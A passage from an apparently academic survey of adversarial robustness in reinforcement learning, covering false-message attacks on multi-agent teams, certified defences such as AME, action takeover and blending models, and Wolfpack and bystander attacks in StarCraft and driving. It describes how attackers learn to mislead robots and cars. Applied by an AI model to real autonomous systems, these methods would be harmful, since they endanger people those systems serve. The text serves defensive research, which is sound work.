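For continuous actions, each coordinate of the chosen action is guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest values that honest groups propose. In Sun and colleagues' example, if honest groups propose driving at 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe too. They acknowledge that an action within the range can still be unsafe. Suppose a car is approaching a tree, and 11 honest pairs propose steering left while 10 propose steering right. If an attacker makes the other 15 pairs propose going straight ahead, the median becomes straight ahead and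 the car hits the tree. The guarantee still holds, because straight ahead lies between left and right.

The reward guarantee for discrete actions follows from the guarantee for single actions. If the vote condition holds at every step, the agent's total reward under attack is at least the lowest total that the ablation policy, which draws a random group of messages at each step, could earn in an unattacked run. This is because at least one honest group supports each action the agent takes, so the ablation policy could have drawn those groups and produced the same run. Sun and colleagues also require the median condition, although their proof does not use it.

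This compares AME's reward under attack with the reward of the worst unattacked run, not the average one, and the worst run may be very bad. Its reward is also hard to measure, though Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it by running the ablation policy during training. Suppose the worst run requires taking an action that only 4 of the 36 pairs support at each of ten consecutive steps. Random draws would produce that sequence about once in 3.5 billion attempts, while an attacker could force it every time by changing 15 votes at each step. The lowest reward seen in training is therefore probably higher than the true minimum.

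For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues bound the loss relative to the ablation policy's average unattacked value:

loss ≤ (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions within the honest range, and V_max is the largest possible absolute value. The term ε_P measures how much the choice between two such actions can change the next-state distribution. It is twice the total variation distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

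Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that ε_R and ε_P are both 0.01. With γ = 0.9, a policy can be worth at most 10 and the loss is at most 1, which is a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the maximum value and the bound on the loss are both 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. The problem is worse in deterministic environments. If two actions always lead to different positions, even a millimetre apart, ε_P is 2 and the bound is uninformative at any usual discount factor. In such environments, the guaranteed range for each action is more informative than the reward bound.

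### Information that few agents have

Both guarantees compare AME with a policy that reads only k messages rather than all of them. Suppose that one of a robot's nine teammates sees an obstacle in its path. At k = 2, only 8 of the 36 pairs of messages contain the warning. If the other 28 pairs vote to carry on, the robot hits the obstacle even with no attacker present. The certificate is still valid, because 28 votes are well above the threshold of 16, but it guarantees only that honest messages support the action, not that the action is right.

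The ablation policy might do better than the ensemble built from it. If it draws a new pair of messages at each of ten steps as the robot approaches, it has a 92% chance of drawing the warning at least once. The ensemble repeats the same 28-to-8 vote at every step and never brakes.

Without an attacker, three witnesses are enough to win the vote for braking, because 21 pairs then contain a warning. If the attacker can replace two messages, braking needs seven witnesses out of nine. The attacker can then silence two of them and control 15 votes, but braking still wins 20 to 16. A simpler rule, to brake when at least three messages report an obstacle, would need only five witnesses, because three warnings remain after the attacker silences two. Two false alarms cannot trigger this rule. The vote needs more witnesses because it counts a teammate who saw nothing as evidence that nothing is there.

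### Remembering past messages

In the proofs, the policy can use its own history of observations and actions. If the history also includes past messages, an earlier false message can affect every group, including those whose current messages are all true.

This matters in one of Sun and colleagues' own tasks, where each agent stores the latest message from each of its eight teammates. If the attacker always controls the same two senders, at most two stored messages are false. If the attacker switches to two different senders at every step, six of the eight could be false after three steps. C would then have to count the false messages in memory, not those that arrive at each step.

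A recurrent policy, which carries a memory state from one step to the next, has the same problem. Giving each pair of senders its own memory would protect against an attacker who never switches senders. But an attacker who moves to two new senders out of nine at every step would leave 21 pairs with a clean memory after one step, 10 after two, 3 after three and none after four. Limiting the memory to the current and previous steps protects better, because it can then contain false messages from at most four senders, which AME can still handle at k = 1.

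### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested AME with k = 2 on three tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents with short-range sensors look for food of their own colour among poison and around an obstacle. An agent loses 0.5 points at every step until it has eaten all its food, and another point when it touches poison. Each episode lasts 200 steps. An agent that sees a teammate's food sends that teammate its own location and its distance from the food. FoodCollector has two versions, with discrete moves or continuous accelerations.

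In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers over 50 steps. Each distributor tells the others what its customers have asked for, which helps them all estimate demand. A distributor loses reward when its stock does not match its orders.

The simpler attackers sent random extreme values or rearranged the demand figures, for example by swapping those of the most and least popular products. A stronger attacker used reinforcement learning to learn which false messages to send. This attacker needs no gradients, so the protection that AME's vote and median give against it does not come from making gradients hard to compute.

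The two baselines were an undefended agent and an adversarially trained one. Sun and colleagues trained the second in alternation with two learned message attackers, so its training included the kind of large changes it later faced, rather than small l_p changes.

They report the rewards as plots, averaged over five training runs. The table shows the reward pattern next to the number of pairs that contain only true messages.

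| False messages (C) | Honest pairs in FoodCollector (of 28) | Honest pairs in InventoryManager (of 36) | AME under the attacks | Both baselines under the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 36 | No attack | No attack |
| 1 | 21 | 28 | Close to its unattacked reward | Sharp drop |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | Close to its unattacked reward | Sharp drop |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | Better than both baselines, but the median condition fails | Sharp drop |

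Under the learned attacks, both baselines sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. Adversarial training protected the agent no better than having no defence. Sun and colleagues suggest that the team was too large, the false messages too different from the true ones, and the identity of the attackers too uncertain for the agent to adapt. In FoodCollector, they shuffled the messages before passing them to the baselines. Shuffling halved the training time but probably made it harder for an agent to learn which senders to distrust.

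The result for three false messages is weaker evidence than the others because it relies on a learned attack, which Sun and colleagues treat as a worst case. A learned attacker can miss the strongest attack, as one did when it failed to harm an undefended Pong agent. For two false messages in the continuous tasks, the median condition keeps actions within the honest range under any attack.

The tasks also make the defence's job easier in some respects. Agents in FoodCollector and InventoryManager affect each other only through messages, so a misled agent does not obstruct its teammates. Their messages report only what they have observed themselves, so honest agents do not pass on lies. In FoodCollector, only a teammate that passes the food can report it, but stored messages probably reduce the reliance on a single witness, because several teammates may report the same food at different times.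 A task in which warnings are rare and urgent would be a harder test.

The third task, a version of MNIST classification, lacks some of these simplifications. Nine agents each see a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, move around the image for five steps while exchanging learned messages of 32 numbers, and then identify the digit together. They use recurrent networks, and each message depends on what the sender has received, so false information can persist and spread in ways that the certificate does not cover. AME still kept its precision under learned attacks that misled both baselines. It also did well when six of the eight messages an agent received were random, which left only one of the 28 possible pairs of messages free of false information. Random messages are a weak attack, however, because they do not consistently favor the same wrong answer.

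Sun and colleagues also combined AME with QMIX, an algorithm that trains a team on a shared reward, in the discrete version of FoodCollector. AME again made the agents much more robust than QMIX alone.

### Larger groups and fewer groups

In the discrete version of FoodCollector, increasing k raised the reward without an attack but lowered it when two messages were false. Larger groups of messages contain more information but are more likely to include a false one. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k that satisfies the median condition. They also suggest training several policies with different values of k and choosing among them at run time. Even with k above the recommended limit, AME was more robust than the baselines.

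In a large team, running the policy on every group may take too long. With 30 agents and k = 5, there are 118,755 groups. Sun and colleagues therefore let the agent sample D groups at random at each step, so the certificate holds only with a certain probability. The next table gives the chance that most of the sampled pairs are honest with N = 10, C = 2 and k = 2.

| Pairs sampled (D) | Chance of an honest majority |
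|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 25 | 94% |
| 31 or more | 100% |

Sampling therefore saves little if the agent needs certainty. Even with a 94% chance of an honest majority at each step, the chance of one at all 200 steps of an episode is about 4 in a million. Sun and colleagues find this weakness in randomised ablation. Voting can give better odds than taking the median. If all five sampled pairs agree on an action, it lacks honest support only if every pair contains a false message, which happens in just 0.8% of random draws.

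The experimental results were much better than these probabilities suggest. In FoodCollector with two false messages, AME earned less reward as D fell, but even at D = 1 it did much better than the undefended agent. At D = 1, AME takes no vote and acts on a single random pair of messages, which contains no false message in 54% of draws. Some of AME's practical benefit may therefore come from training the policy to rely on only two messages, which makes it less likely to receive a false one.

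### Other defences against false messages

Most other defences are designed to identify or repair false messages, or to train the agents to cope with them. Xue and colleagues place a filter between the senders and the receivers. A detector estimates the probability that each message is false, and a second network, the reconstructor, is trained to restore the suspicious ones. During training, the filter learns from the team's reward, labels that identify the false messages, and the original messages. The reconstructor is also trained on true messages, which it should leave unchanged, so that a false alarm does less harm.

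To prepare the filter for attackers who adapt to it, Xue and colleagues treat attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

1. They keep a collection of attackers and a collection of filters, and measure the team's reward for every pairing.
2. They calculate an equilibrium, which gives the probability with which each side should use each of its members.
3. They train a new attacker against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers.
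4. They add both to the collections and repeat.

Suppose one filter keeps a reward of 10 against attack A and 2 against attack B, while another keeps 4 and 8. The worst case is 2 for the first filter and 4 for the second. A defender who picks the first filter with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 can expect a reward of 6 against either attack. This is better than either filter's worst case, but it is guaranteed only against mixtures of A and B. A new attack could do more damage than either. Xue and colleagues report that their method significantly improved the robustness of several communication methods, but they offer no certificate.

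In 2020, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok proposed using a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to estimate the probability that each partner is truthful. Xue and colleagues object that the method works only for agents that combine messages by attention, which weights inputs by relevance, and that its performance against deliberately designed attacks is unclear.

In *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues use adversarial training with a population of message attackers that evolves as the team learns, because a team trained against a single attacker may cope badly with others. In their experiments, the method was at least as robust as rival methods.

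A simulated attacker can also block messages instead of falsifying them. If it learns to block the most important channels at each step, the agents have to learn to cope without any particular channel. This encourages the overlap in information that AME needs. But a missing message is easier to handle than a convincing false one, and this training gives no guarantee against false messages.

Proofs exist for other attacks on teams. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends noise-based smoothing to cooperative agents and certifies policies for teams of two and four. Smoothing only covers changes that are small compared with the noise, so it does not protect against a message the attacker has completely replaced.

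| Defence | Main idea | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AME | Vote or median over groups of messages | Proof for up to C arbitrary false messages, and tests |
| Xue and colleagues | Detect and restore false messages | Tests |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Estimate whether each sender is truthful | Tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | Train against an evolving population of attackers | Tests |
| Blocking important channels | Train agents not to depend on a few links | Tests |
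| Mu and colleagues | Smooth the policy with noise | Proof for small changes, and tests |

The defences can also work together. Sun and colleagues use AME's policy as a detector. They set k = 1, compute the action that each message alone would lead to, and measure its distance from the median action. Over twenty episodes with two attackers and six honest senders, the attackers' messages led to clearly more distant actions on average. An attacker could reduce this distance by telling smaller lies, but these would probably also do less harm.

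Removing false messages first would let AME use larger groups of messages. With 30 agents and three false messages, the largest group size k that satisfies the median condition is 5. If the detector removes one of the false messages, k can rise to 8. But if it removes a true message instead, three of the remaining 28 messages are false, and at k = 8 only about 35% of the groups contain no false messages. The median condition then fails without the agent being able to tell.

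## What changes when the attacker alters actions?

A drone can read its sensors correctly and outvote every false message, yet still crash if its motors receive a different command from the one it chose. An attacker who breaks into the link between the controller and the motors can cause this, and so can a worn gearbox. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) introduced two formal models of altered actions.

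### Takeover and blending

In their probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP), an adversary takes over with probability α at each step. If the agent follows the policy π and the adversary follows π̄, the environment receives action a in state s with probability

(1 − α)π(a | s) + απ̄(a | s).

In their noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the agent and the adversary both act at every step. The agent chooses a, the adversary chooses b, and the environment receives the weighted average

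(1 − α)a + αb.

In both models, the adversary knows the state, may choose any action open to the agent, and tries to minimize the agent's total reward. Blending only works for actions with a meaningful average, such as motor torques. Takeover also works for separate moves, such as those in a board game. Tessler and colleagues compare takeover to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as an unexpected load on a robot.

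Suppose α is 0.1 and commands run from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). The agent always commands 1 and the adversary always commands −1. Blending gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at every step. Takeover also averages 0.8, but it affects individual moves very differently, giving −1 at a tenth of the steps and 1 at the rest.

| Situation | Blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| One critical move that must go forward | Always succeeds | Fails 10% of the time |
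| Ten critical moves that must all go forward | Always succeed | At least one fails 65% of the time |
| A jump that needs a command of at least 0.9 | Always fails | Fails 10% of the time |
| A gentle correction of 0.05 | Becomes −0.055 | Becomes −1 10% of the time |

Blending can reverse only commands weaker than α/(1 − α), which is about 0.11 here. Takeover can reverse a full-strength swerve, but it usually leaves the agent in full control, which blending never does. An agent that is safe under one threat model may therefore be unsafe under the other, even with the same α.

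### Why blending may call for a random policy

An attack on observations can leave an agent with no policy that is best from every state. Under takeover, such a policy always exists, and it never needs to choose at random. The best value the agent can guarantee is

V*(s) = (1 − α) max_a Q*(s, a) + α min_b Q*(s, b),

where Q*(s, a) is the expected reward if the environment receives a in state s and the same threat continues afterwards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, prove a version of this equation for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The agent's choice and the adversary's choice appear in separate terms because only one of them acts at a time. The agent can therefore take the action with the highest Q*, whatever the adversary would do at that step.

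The threat still affects the agent's behaviour, because Q* includes the harm from later takeovers. Suppose a robot walks five steps along the edge of a cliff and α is 0.1. A single takeover would push it off, so it survives 59% of the time. If it walks one cell further from the edge and returns to that row after each push, the adversary needs two takeovers in a row. Even if this route takes seven steps, the robot survives about 95% of the time.

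With blending, both choices affect the same executed action, so the equation does not separate. Tessler and colleagues give an example with a single state and a reward of a² for commands between −1 and 1. The task rewards strong commands in either direction, as when a car must swerve left or right around an obstacle. If α is 0.1 and the agent always commands 1, the adversary responds with −1, the executed command is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent tosses a coin between 1 and −1, its expected reward is

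½(0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½(−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b².

The adversary does best by choosing b = 0, which leaves the agent with 0.81. At α = 0.5, the agent earns 0 with the best fixed command and 0.25 with the coin toss.

The coin toss helps only if the adversary chooses b before it learns the result. An attacker on the link to the motors could read each command first, choose b = −1 when the command is 1 and b = 1 when it is −1, and keep the reward at 0.64. In the takeover model, reading the command gives the adversary no advantage because it discards the command.

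### Budgets across motors and time

A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, one for each motor. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the attacker an l_infinity budget ε, so the environment receives a + δ with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2020) proposed attacks constrained across both action dimensions and time.

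The norm determines whether the attacker can concentrate its change on one part of the action. Suppose a robot has eight motors. With an l_infinity budget of 0.1, the attacker can shift all eight motor commands by 0.1 but none by more. With an l_1 budget of 0.8, it can shift all eight by 0.1 or a single one by 0.8. With an l_2 budget of 0.8, it can shift one by 0.8 or all eight by about 0.28.

A budget over time works in the same way. In the example with α = 0.1, blending changes the command by 0.2 at every step, while takeover changes it by 2 at a tenth of the steps. Over 100 steps, each changes the command by a total of 20 on average. An attacker who can divide the same total freely could use it for ten full reversals at steps of its choice. If the episode depends on one critical move, the takeover adversary has a 10% chance of controlling that move, but this attacker can reverse it with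 certainty. Takeover is therefore a better model of random faults than of an intruder who chooses when to act.

If the attacker may override any m actions, the agent's best guaranteed value follows from an equation much like the one for takeover:

V_m(s) = min{ max_a Q_m(s, a), min_b Q_{m−1}(s, b) }.

Here Q_m(s, a) is the value of executing a when m overrides remain afterwards. The attacker either lets the agent's best action through or uses an override to replace it with the worst one. The agent again doesn't need to randomize, but its best action may depend on m. It could often count the overrides by comparing its commands with their results.

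### Training agents to withstand altered actions

Tessler and colleagues train two neural networks together, one for the agent and one for the adversary:

1. Both networks propose an action, and the environment receives one of the two (takeover) or their blend.
2. A critic learns the value of the resulting mixture.
3. The agent's network moves towards actions with higher value, and the adversary's towards actions with lower value. In the takeover version, the agent's network gets ten updates for each update of the adversary's.

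In most of the MuJoCo tasks tested, agents trained with takeover or blending got higher rewards than agents trained with ordinary DDPG, even without perturbations. The exception discussed is balancing a pole, where takeover training did worse, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task. On Hopper, takeover training worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while small changes in settings could radically alter the results of blending training. The agent's network always outputs the same action for a given state, although the best policy under blending may be random.

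These results are better evidence about faults than about attacks. In their tests, Tessler and colleagues varied the robot's mass and replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, but they did not use an adversary that had learned to exploit the agent.

Liu and colleagues provide guarantees for takeover in small environments. Their algorithm keeps a high and a low estimate of each action's value. The agent follows the high estimates, which encourages exploration, and a simulated adversary follows the low ones. With high probability, the policy's reward under the worst takeovers is at least the low estimate for the whole policy. For S states, A actions and H steps, the number of episodes needed to come within η of the best guaranteed reward grows as SAH³/η² when η is small, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate matches the known minimum for ordinary tasks, so by this measure robustness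 to takeover makes learning no harder. Even so, with 100 states, ten actions, 20 steps and η = 0.2, the formula gives 200 million episodes before constants and logarithms.

Nie and colleagues avoid training a separate adversary. They train a second critic, Q_adv, which assumes that the worst allowed change will follow at every later step:

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_s′[ min over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of E_a′ Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ].

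The policy maximises a weighted sum of the ordinary critic's estimate and Q_adv's estimate for the worst perturbed action. When the gradients of these two terms conflict, the method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other.

Nie and colleagues tested agents on two simple control tasks and five MuJoCo robots, training with ε between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the task. The table shows average rewards for agents based on TD3, a successor of DDPG, without an attack and under the strongest of four attacks. This attack adds the change that minimises Q_adv, using a critic that Nie and colleagues trained separately for each agent. The column for takeover or blending gives the higher of the two scores in each test.

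| Task | TD3, no defence | TD3 with random action noise in training | Takeover or blending training | TD3 with Q_adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

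The direction of a change matters far more than its size. Random changes of up to ε reduced the undefended Ant agent's reward by 2%, changes of exactly ε in random directions reduced it by 16%, and the strongest attack reduced it by 87%.

The Q_adv agents had the highest average reward in every test in the table, but their lead under the strongest attack was small. On Walker2d, for example, they scored 1172 (standard error 317), while the next best method scored 1070 (standard error 229). The Q_adv agents lost about three quarters of their normal reward on every task except Ant. The method's clearest improvement was with PPO on Hopper, where it raised the reward under the strongest attack from 1473 to 2575.

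The scores for takeover and blending training contradict Tessler and colleagues' finding that such training usually improves ordinary performance. On Ant and HalfCheetah, agents trained this way lost more than 80% of their unattacked reward. Tessler and colleagues built their method on DDPG, which may explain some of the gap between it and TD3.

### Overriding several members of a team

In a team, one agent can often make up for another's forced mistake. The attack described by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, aims at the agents that would do so. The attacker does not add a hostile agent but overrides the actions of the team's own members:

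1. A planning network predicts how much damage an attack would do at each of the next 20 steps, and the attacker favours the most damaging moments.
2. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that most reduces the team's estimated value.
3. It calculates which m teammates would change their behaviour most in response.
4. It overrides the actions of these m teammates for the next few steps.

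The budget is the number of attacked steps. Two attacks per episode, each with one initial step and three follow-up steps, use eight steps. The attacker needs the true state, the agents' actions and the team's value function, so this is a white-box attack.

Lee and colleagues tested the Wolfpack attack in six battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. The table gives average win rates in per cent. The rival attack, EGA, combines several attackers that each override a single agent. The defences all build on the learning algorithm QMIX. ROMANCE trains the team against EGA, and Lee and colleagues' own defence, WALL, trains it against Wolfpack.

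| Training | No attack | Random overrides | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no defence | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random overrides | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

In the battle with eight marines on each side, the Wolfpack attack reduced the undefended team's win rate from 97.6% to 11.4%. But it was weaker than EGA in one battle with three agents, where the win rate was 84.4% under Wolfpack and 72.4% under EGA.

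The Wolfpack attacker overrides several agents at once, so it has more control per step than EGA does. Its choice of targets and timing also matters, since a version that picked the follow-up agents and when to attack at random did less damage. WALL trains the remaining agents to protect those under attack. On average, it resisted EGA better than ROMANCE did, even though ROMANCE was trained against EGA.

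### Attacks through opponents and bystanders

An attacker who cannot reach the victim's sensors, messages or motors may still be able to join the same environment. Gleave and colleagues gave such attacks the name "adversarial policies". The attacker controls an opponent, which makes only legal moves but learns the ones that lead the victim to fail. As in the learned attacks on observations, the attacker can treat a victim with a fixed policy π as part of its own environment, which here has the transition probabilities

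P(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, b),

where b is the attacker's action and a is the victim's.

This attack has no ε. The attacker can make only the opponent's legal moves, but a legal move may greatly change many of the numbers that the victim observes. All these numbers are true, so a check for tampering would find nothing wrong. The victim fails because its training did not prepare it for the situation.

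Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to bystanders that take no part in the victim's task, such as other cars on a road. Earlier attacks usually rewarded the attacker for its own gain in the task, sometimes minus the victim's reward. A bystander has no gain in the task and may not know the victim's reward, so Peng and colleagues reward it for damage to the victim and for delaying the victim's task.

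The bystanders also see only part of the environment, which makes it hard to measure this damage and delay step by step. Peng and colleagues assume that the attacker learns whether the victim succeeded at the end of each episode. They train a memory network M to predict a reward from each partial observation o_t, so that the predictions add up to a score R based on this result. The network minimises

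(R − Σ_t M(o_t))².

The next table shows how often the victims succeeded with and without an attack.

| Task | No attack | Attack by bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine on each side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight marines on each side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving | 100% | 12% |
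| Crossing an intersection | 72% | 28% |

Peng and colleagues also report that one round of retraining against the attack, and other existing defences, did not stop it.

The driving results are harder to interpret than the StarCraft ones. Three attacking cars faced three victims on the highway and one at the intersection. Three cars can block a road, which would delay any driver. The success rates alone do not show how often the victims made avoidable mistakes and how often the attackers left them no way through.

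### Faults, intruders and the true state

The takeover and blending models describe hijacked commands as well as many everyday faults. Liu and colleagues mention noisy or weak actuators and, in medicine, patients who skip a dose or take too much. A dropped command also fits the takeover model if doing nothing is one of the agent's possible actions.

Neither model describes a permanently jammed motor well. Takeovers happen independently at each step, so with α = 0.1 the chance that ten given consecutive steps are all takeovers is one in ten billion. Blending with the same α changes each motor's command by at most 0.2, but a motor stuck at −1 can be 2 away from its command. A model that limits the number of affected motors, but not the size or duration of the change, would describe this fault better.

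In all of these models, the victim still observes the true state and can respond to the effects of an altered action at the next step. This is one reason action attacks are easier to defend against in theory. Suppose a robot is trying to stay at position 0, an executed command of x moves it by x, and a blending adversary with α = 0.1 always commands −1. If the robot commands 0, it drifts by 0.1 per step, but it sees the drift and can cancel it by commanding about 0.11. If an attacker instead shifts the robot's position reading by 0.1, the robot settles 0.1 away from its target, and its readings show no error.

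Seeing the true state does not help the agent if the harm is irreversible, as when a single takeover pushes a robot off a cliff. It does help the agent notice altered actions, which is partly why Sun and colleagues consider message attacks harder to trace than action attacks. An attacker who controls both the commands and the sensors can hide the results of the altered actions. McMahan and colleagues' general scheme covers such combined attacks, but the PR-MDP and NR-MDP do not.

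## Can one kind of attack be rewritten as another?

A false position reading, a false message and an altered motor command can all make a drone hit the same tree. If every attack of one kind had an exact counterpart of another kind, researchers could prove a result once and use it for both. The counterpart must also stay within the budget of its own threat model, so whether an attack can be rewritten depends on the admissible sets as well as the channels.

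### Messages as blocks of input

A policy's input includes the messages it receives. If each message has d values and the attacker replaces C messages, the false input differs from the true one in at most dC coordinates. Sun and colleagues, who introduced the sparse message model, therefore compare a message attack to an l_0 attack confined to certain coordinates. In their FoodCollector task, an agent reads 93 values from its own observation and eight stored messages of eight values each. An attacker who always falsifies the messages from the same two senders controls 16 of these 157 values.

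These values come in blocks, so the attacker cannot choose them freely. Suppose a drone receives nine messages of 20 values each and C is 2. The attacker can change 40 of the 180 values, but all 40 must lie in the same two messages. This leaves 36 possible sets of 40 values, compared with about 10^40 if the attacker could choose any 40. An l_0 attacker with a budget of three values could change one value in each of three messages, which the sparse model with C = 2 does not allow.

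The blocks make the defender's task much easier. AME decides by vote or median over small groups of messages, and most of those groups must contain only true messages. In this example, its policy can read two whole messages, or 40 values, at a time, because 21 of the 36 pairs contain only true messages. A defender who ignored the blocks would have to form groups of single values and allow for any 40 values to be false. A random pair of values would then be free of false ones 60% of the time, but a random group of three only 47% of the time, so the policy could read only two values at once.

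### How the budgets compare

Suppose the 180 values lie between 0 and 1. An l_infinity attacker may change each value by up to 0.1, while a sparse message attacker may replace any two messages. The table shows the largest change each attacker can make, by several measures.

| Measure | l_infinity attack, ε = 0.1 | Two messages replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Messages changed | 9 | 2 |
| Values changed (l_0) | 180 | 40 |
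| Sum of the changes (l_1) | 18 | 40 |
| Euclidean length of the change (l_2) | 1.34 | 6.32 |
| Largest change to one value (l_infinity) | 0.1 | 1 |

The l_2 figures are √(180 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.34 and √(40 × 1²) ≈ 6.32. To reach 6.32, the attacker must move every value in both messages from one end of its range to the other.

If a sparse attacker can change at most C = 2 messages and an l_infinity attacker can change each value by at most 0.1, each can make attacks that the other can't. Raising a single value from 0 to 1 is allowed under the sparse limit but is ten times the l_infinity budget. Shifting one value in each of three messages by 0.05 fits the l_infinity budget but requires C to be at least 3. Both attackers can make changes that affect at most two messages and shift no value by more than 0.1.

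A large enough norm budget does cover every replacement of two messages, but it also allows attacks on all nine.

| Norm | Budget needed to cover any two replaced messages | What else this budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | 40 | Any change to four values in every message |
| l_1 | 40 | A change of 0.22 to all 180 values |
| l_2 | 6.32 | A change of 0.47 to all 180 values |
| l_infinity | 1 | Replacing all nine messages |

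An l_infinity ball of radius 1 covers the whole message space. An attacker with that budget could send the same nine messages regardless of the true situation, so no policy could guarantee more reward than an agent can without messages. The sparse model also fails to cover the l_infinity attack, because that would require C = 9 and the model allows at most C = 4.

Sun and colleagues argue that their model suits a broader range of applications because it covers realistic attacks that l_p models miss, such as a patch added to an image. The comparison supports this claim for the small l_1, l_2 and l_infinity budgets that most research uses, since a single changed value can exceed such a budget. Counting messages also has the advantage that C stays the same if an engineer rescales the values from 0–1 to 0–255, while ε has to change.

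But the argument does not apply to l_0 budgets, which can cover every sparse message attack. It also leaves out attacks that only the l_infinity model covers. If an attacker shifts the satellite signal that all nine teammates use by a few metres, every message is slightly wrong and C is 9, even if the error would hardly affect the victim. The sparse model also assumes the victim's own observation is correct, so it covers a patch on a teammate's image that arrives as a message, but not the same patch on the victim's own camera image.

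The general scheme of McMahan and colleagues can express both models, because it treats messages as part of the observation and does not restrict the shape of the admissible set. It could also express an attacker who changes up to C messages in any way and every other value by at most ε. A message attack can therefore always be written as an observation attack, though its norm is often not small.

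### From observations to actions

If a policy has no memory, a false observation affects the environment only through the action the victim takes. When the attacker shows ŝ in state s, the victim draws its action from π(· | ŝ), which has the same effect as seeing s and following a different policy. Zhang and colleagues use this equivalence to merge a fixed victim and a fixed attacker into one policy. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun and colleagues extend the equivalence to action attacks, which also amount to replacing the victim's policy.

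Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, define the set of actions an observation attacker can cause. For a policy that always picks the same action for a given input, the set is

A_adv(s, π) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ in B(s) }.

They then calculate the value of each action under the strongest attack:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E_s′[ min over a′ in A_adv(s′, π) of Q(s′, a′) ].

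This equation includes only the actions that false observations lead to, not the observations themselves. An action attacker who could execute exactly the actions in A_adv(s, π) would therefore do the same damage. Liang and colleagues note that their method also works for action attacks if A_adv is replaced by the set of actions the attacker can force.

Suppose a car can brake, steer or accelerate, and takes the action with the highest score. Across all the observations in B(s), the score for braking ranges from 5 to 7, for steering from 4 to 6 and for accelerating from 1 to 3. No false observation in B(s) can make the car accelerate, because braking always scores higher. If the worst-case values of the three actions are 10, 6 and −50, the observation attacker cannot reduce the car's value below 6, while an attacker who chooses the car's action can reduce it to −50.

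In practice, Liang and colleagues calculate a set that may be larger than A_adv, using the same kind of output bounds that certify single actions. With two motors, for example, the bounds may show that either command could rise to 0.5. The calculated set then includes both commands rising to 0.5 together, even if no single false observation causes this. Including extra actions can lower the worst-case value but cannot raise it, so the calculation errs on the safe side. However, the method estimates this value with a trained neural network, so the result is not a certificate.

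An observation attack can be rewritten as an action attack, but the reverse does not hold, because an action attacker can force actions that no false observation would cause. An extreme case is an agent that ignores its observations. In the three-state environment of Zhang and colleagues, an agent that chooses between its two actions by tossing a coin earns 50 however the attacker falsifies its observations. An attacker who controls its actions can pick the unrewarded action at every step, so that the agent earns nothing.

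Even rewriting an observation attack as an action attack fails under the usual models of action attacks. A false observation might turn the victim's command from full forward to full reverse at every step. With α = 0.1, a takeover adversary acts at only a tenth of the steps on average, and a blending adversary can change a command between −1 and 1 by at most 0.2. To reproduce the observation attack, the action attacker needs a set of admissible actions derived from the victim's own policy.

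This qualifies the claim in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that an agent robust to changes in its policy is robust to both observation and action attacks. The claim is true only if the changes considered include every change either attacker can cause. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that an action attacker may still cause an agent that withstands observation attacks to fail.

Sun and colleagues say the director in their director-and-actor attack could also guide an action attack, with an actor that alters the action directly instead of searching for a false observation. They also suggest combining several actors under one director to attack both observations and actions.

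The same reasoning extends to messages. If an AME agent's honest pairs of messages give 17 votes to north and 4 to east, an attacker who controls the other 15 votes can make either direction win, but no third action. For that step, the attack is equivalent to an action attack that may choose only north or east. Liang and colleagues do not apply their equation to messages, but the equation requires only a set of possible actions, which the vote provides.

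### What memory changes

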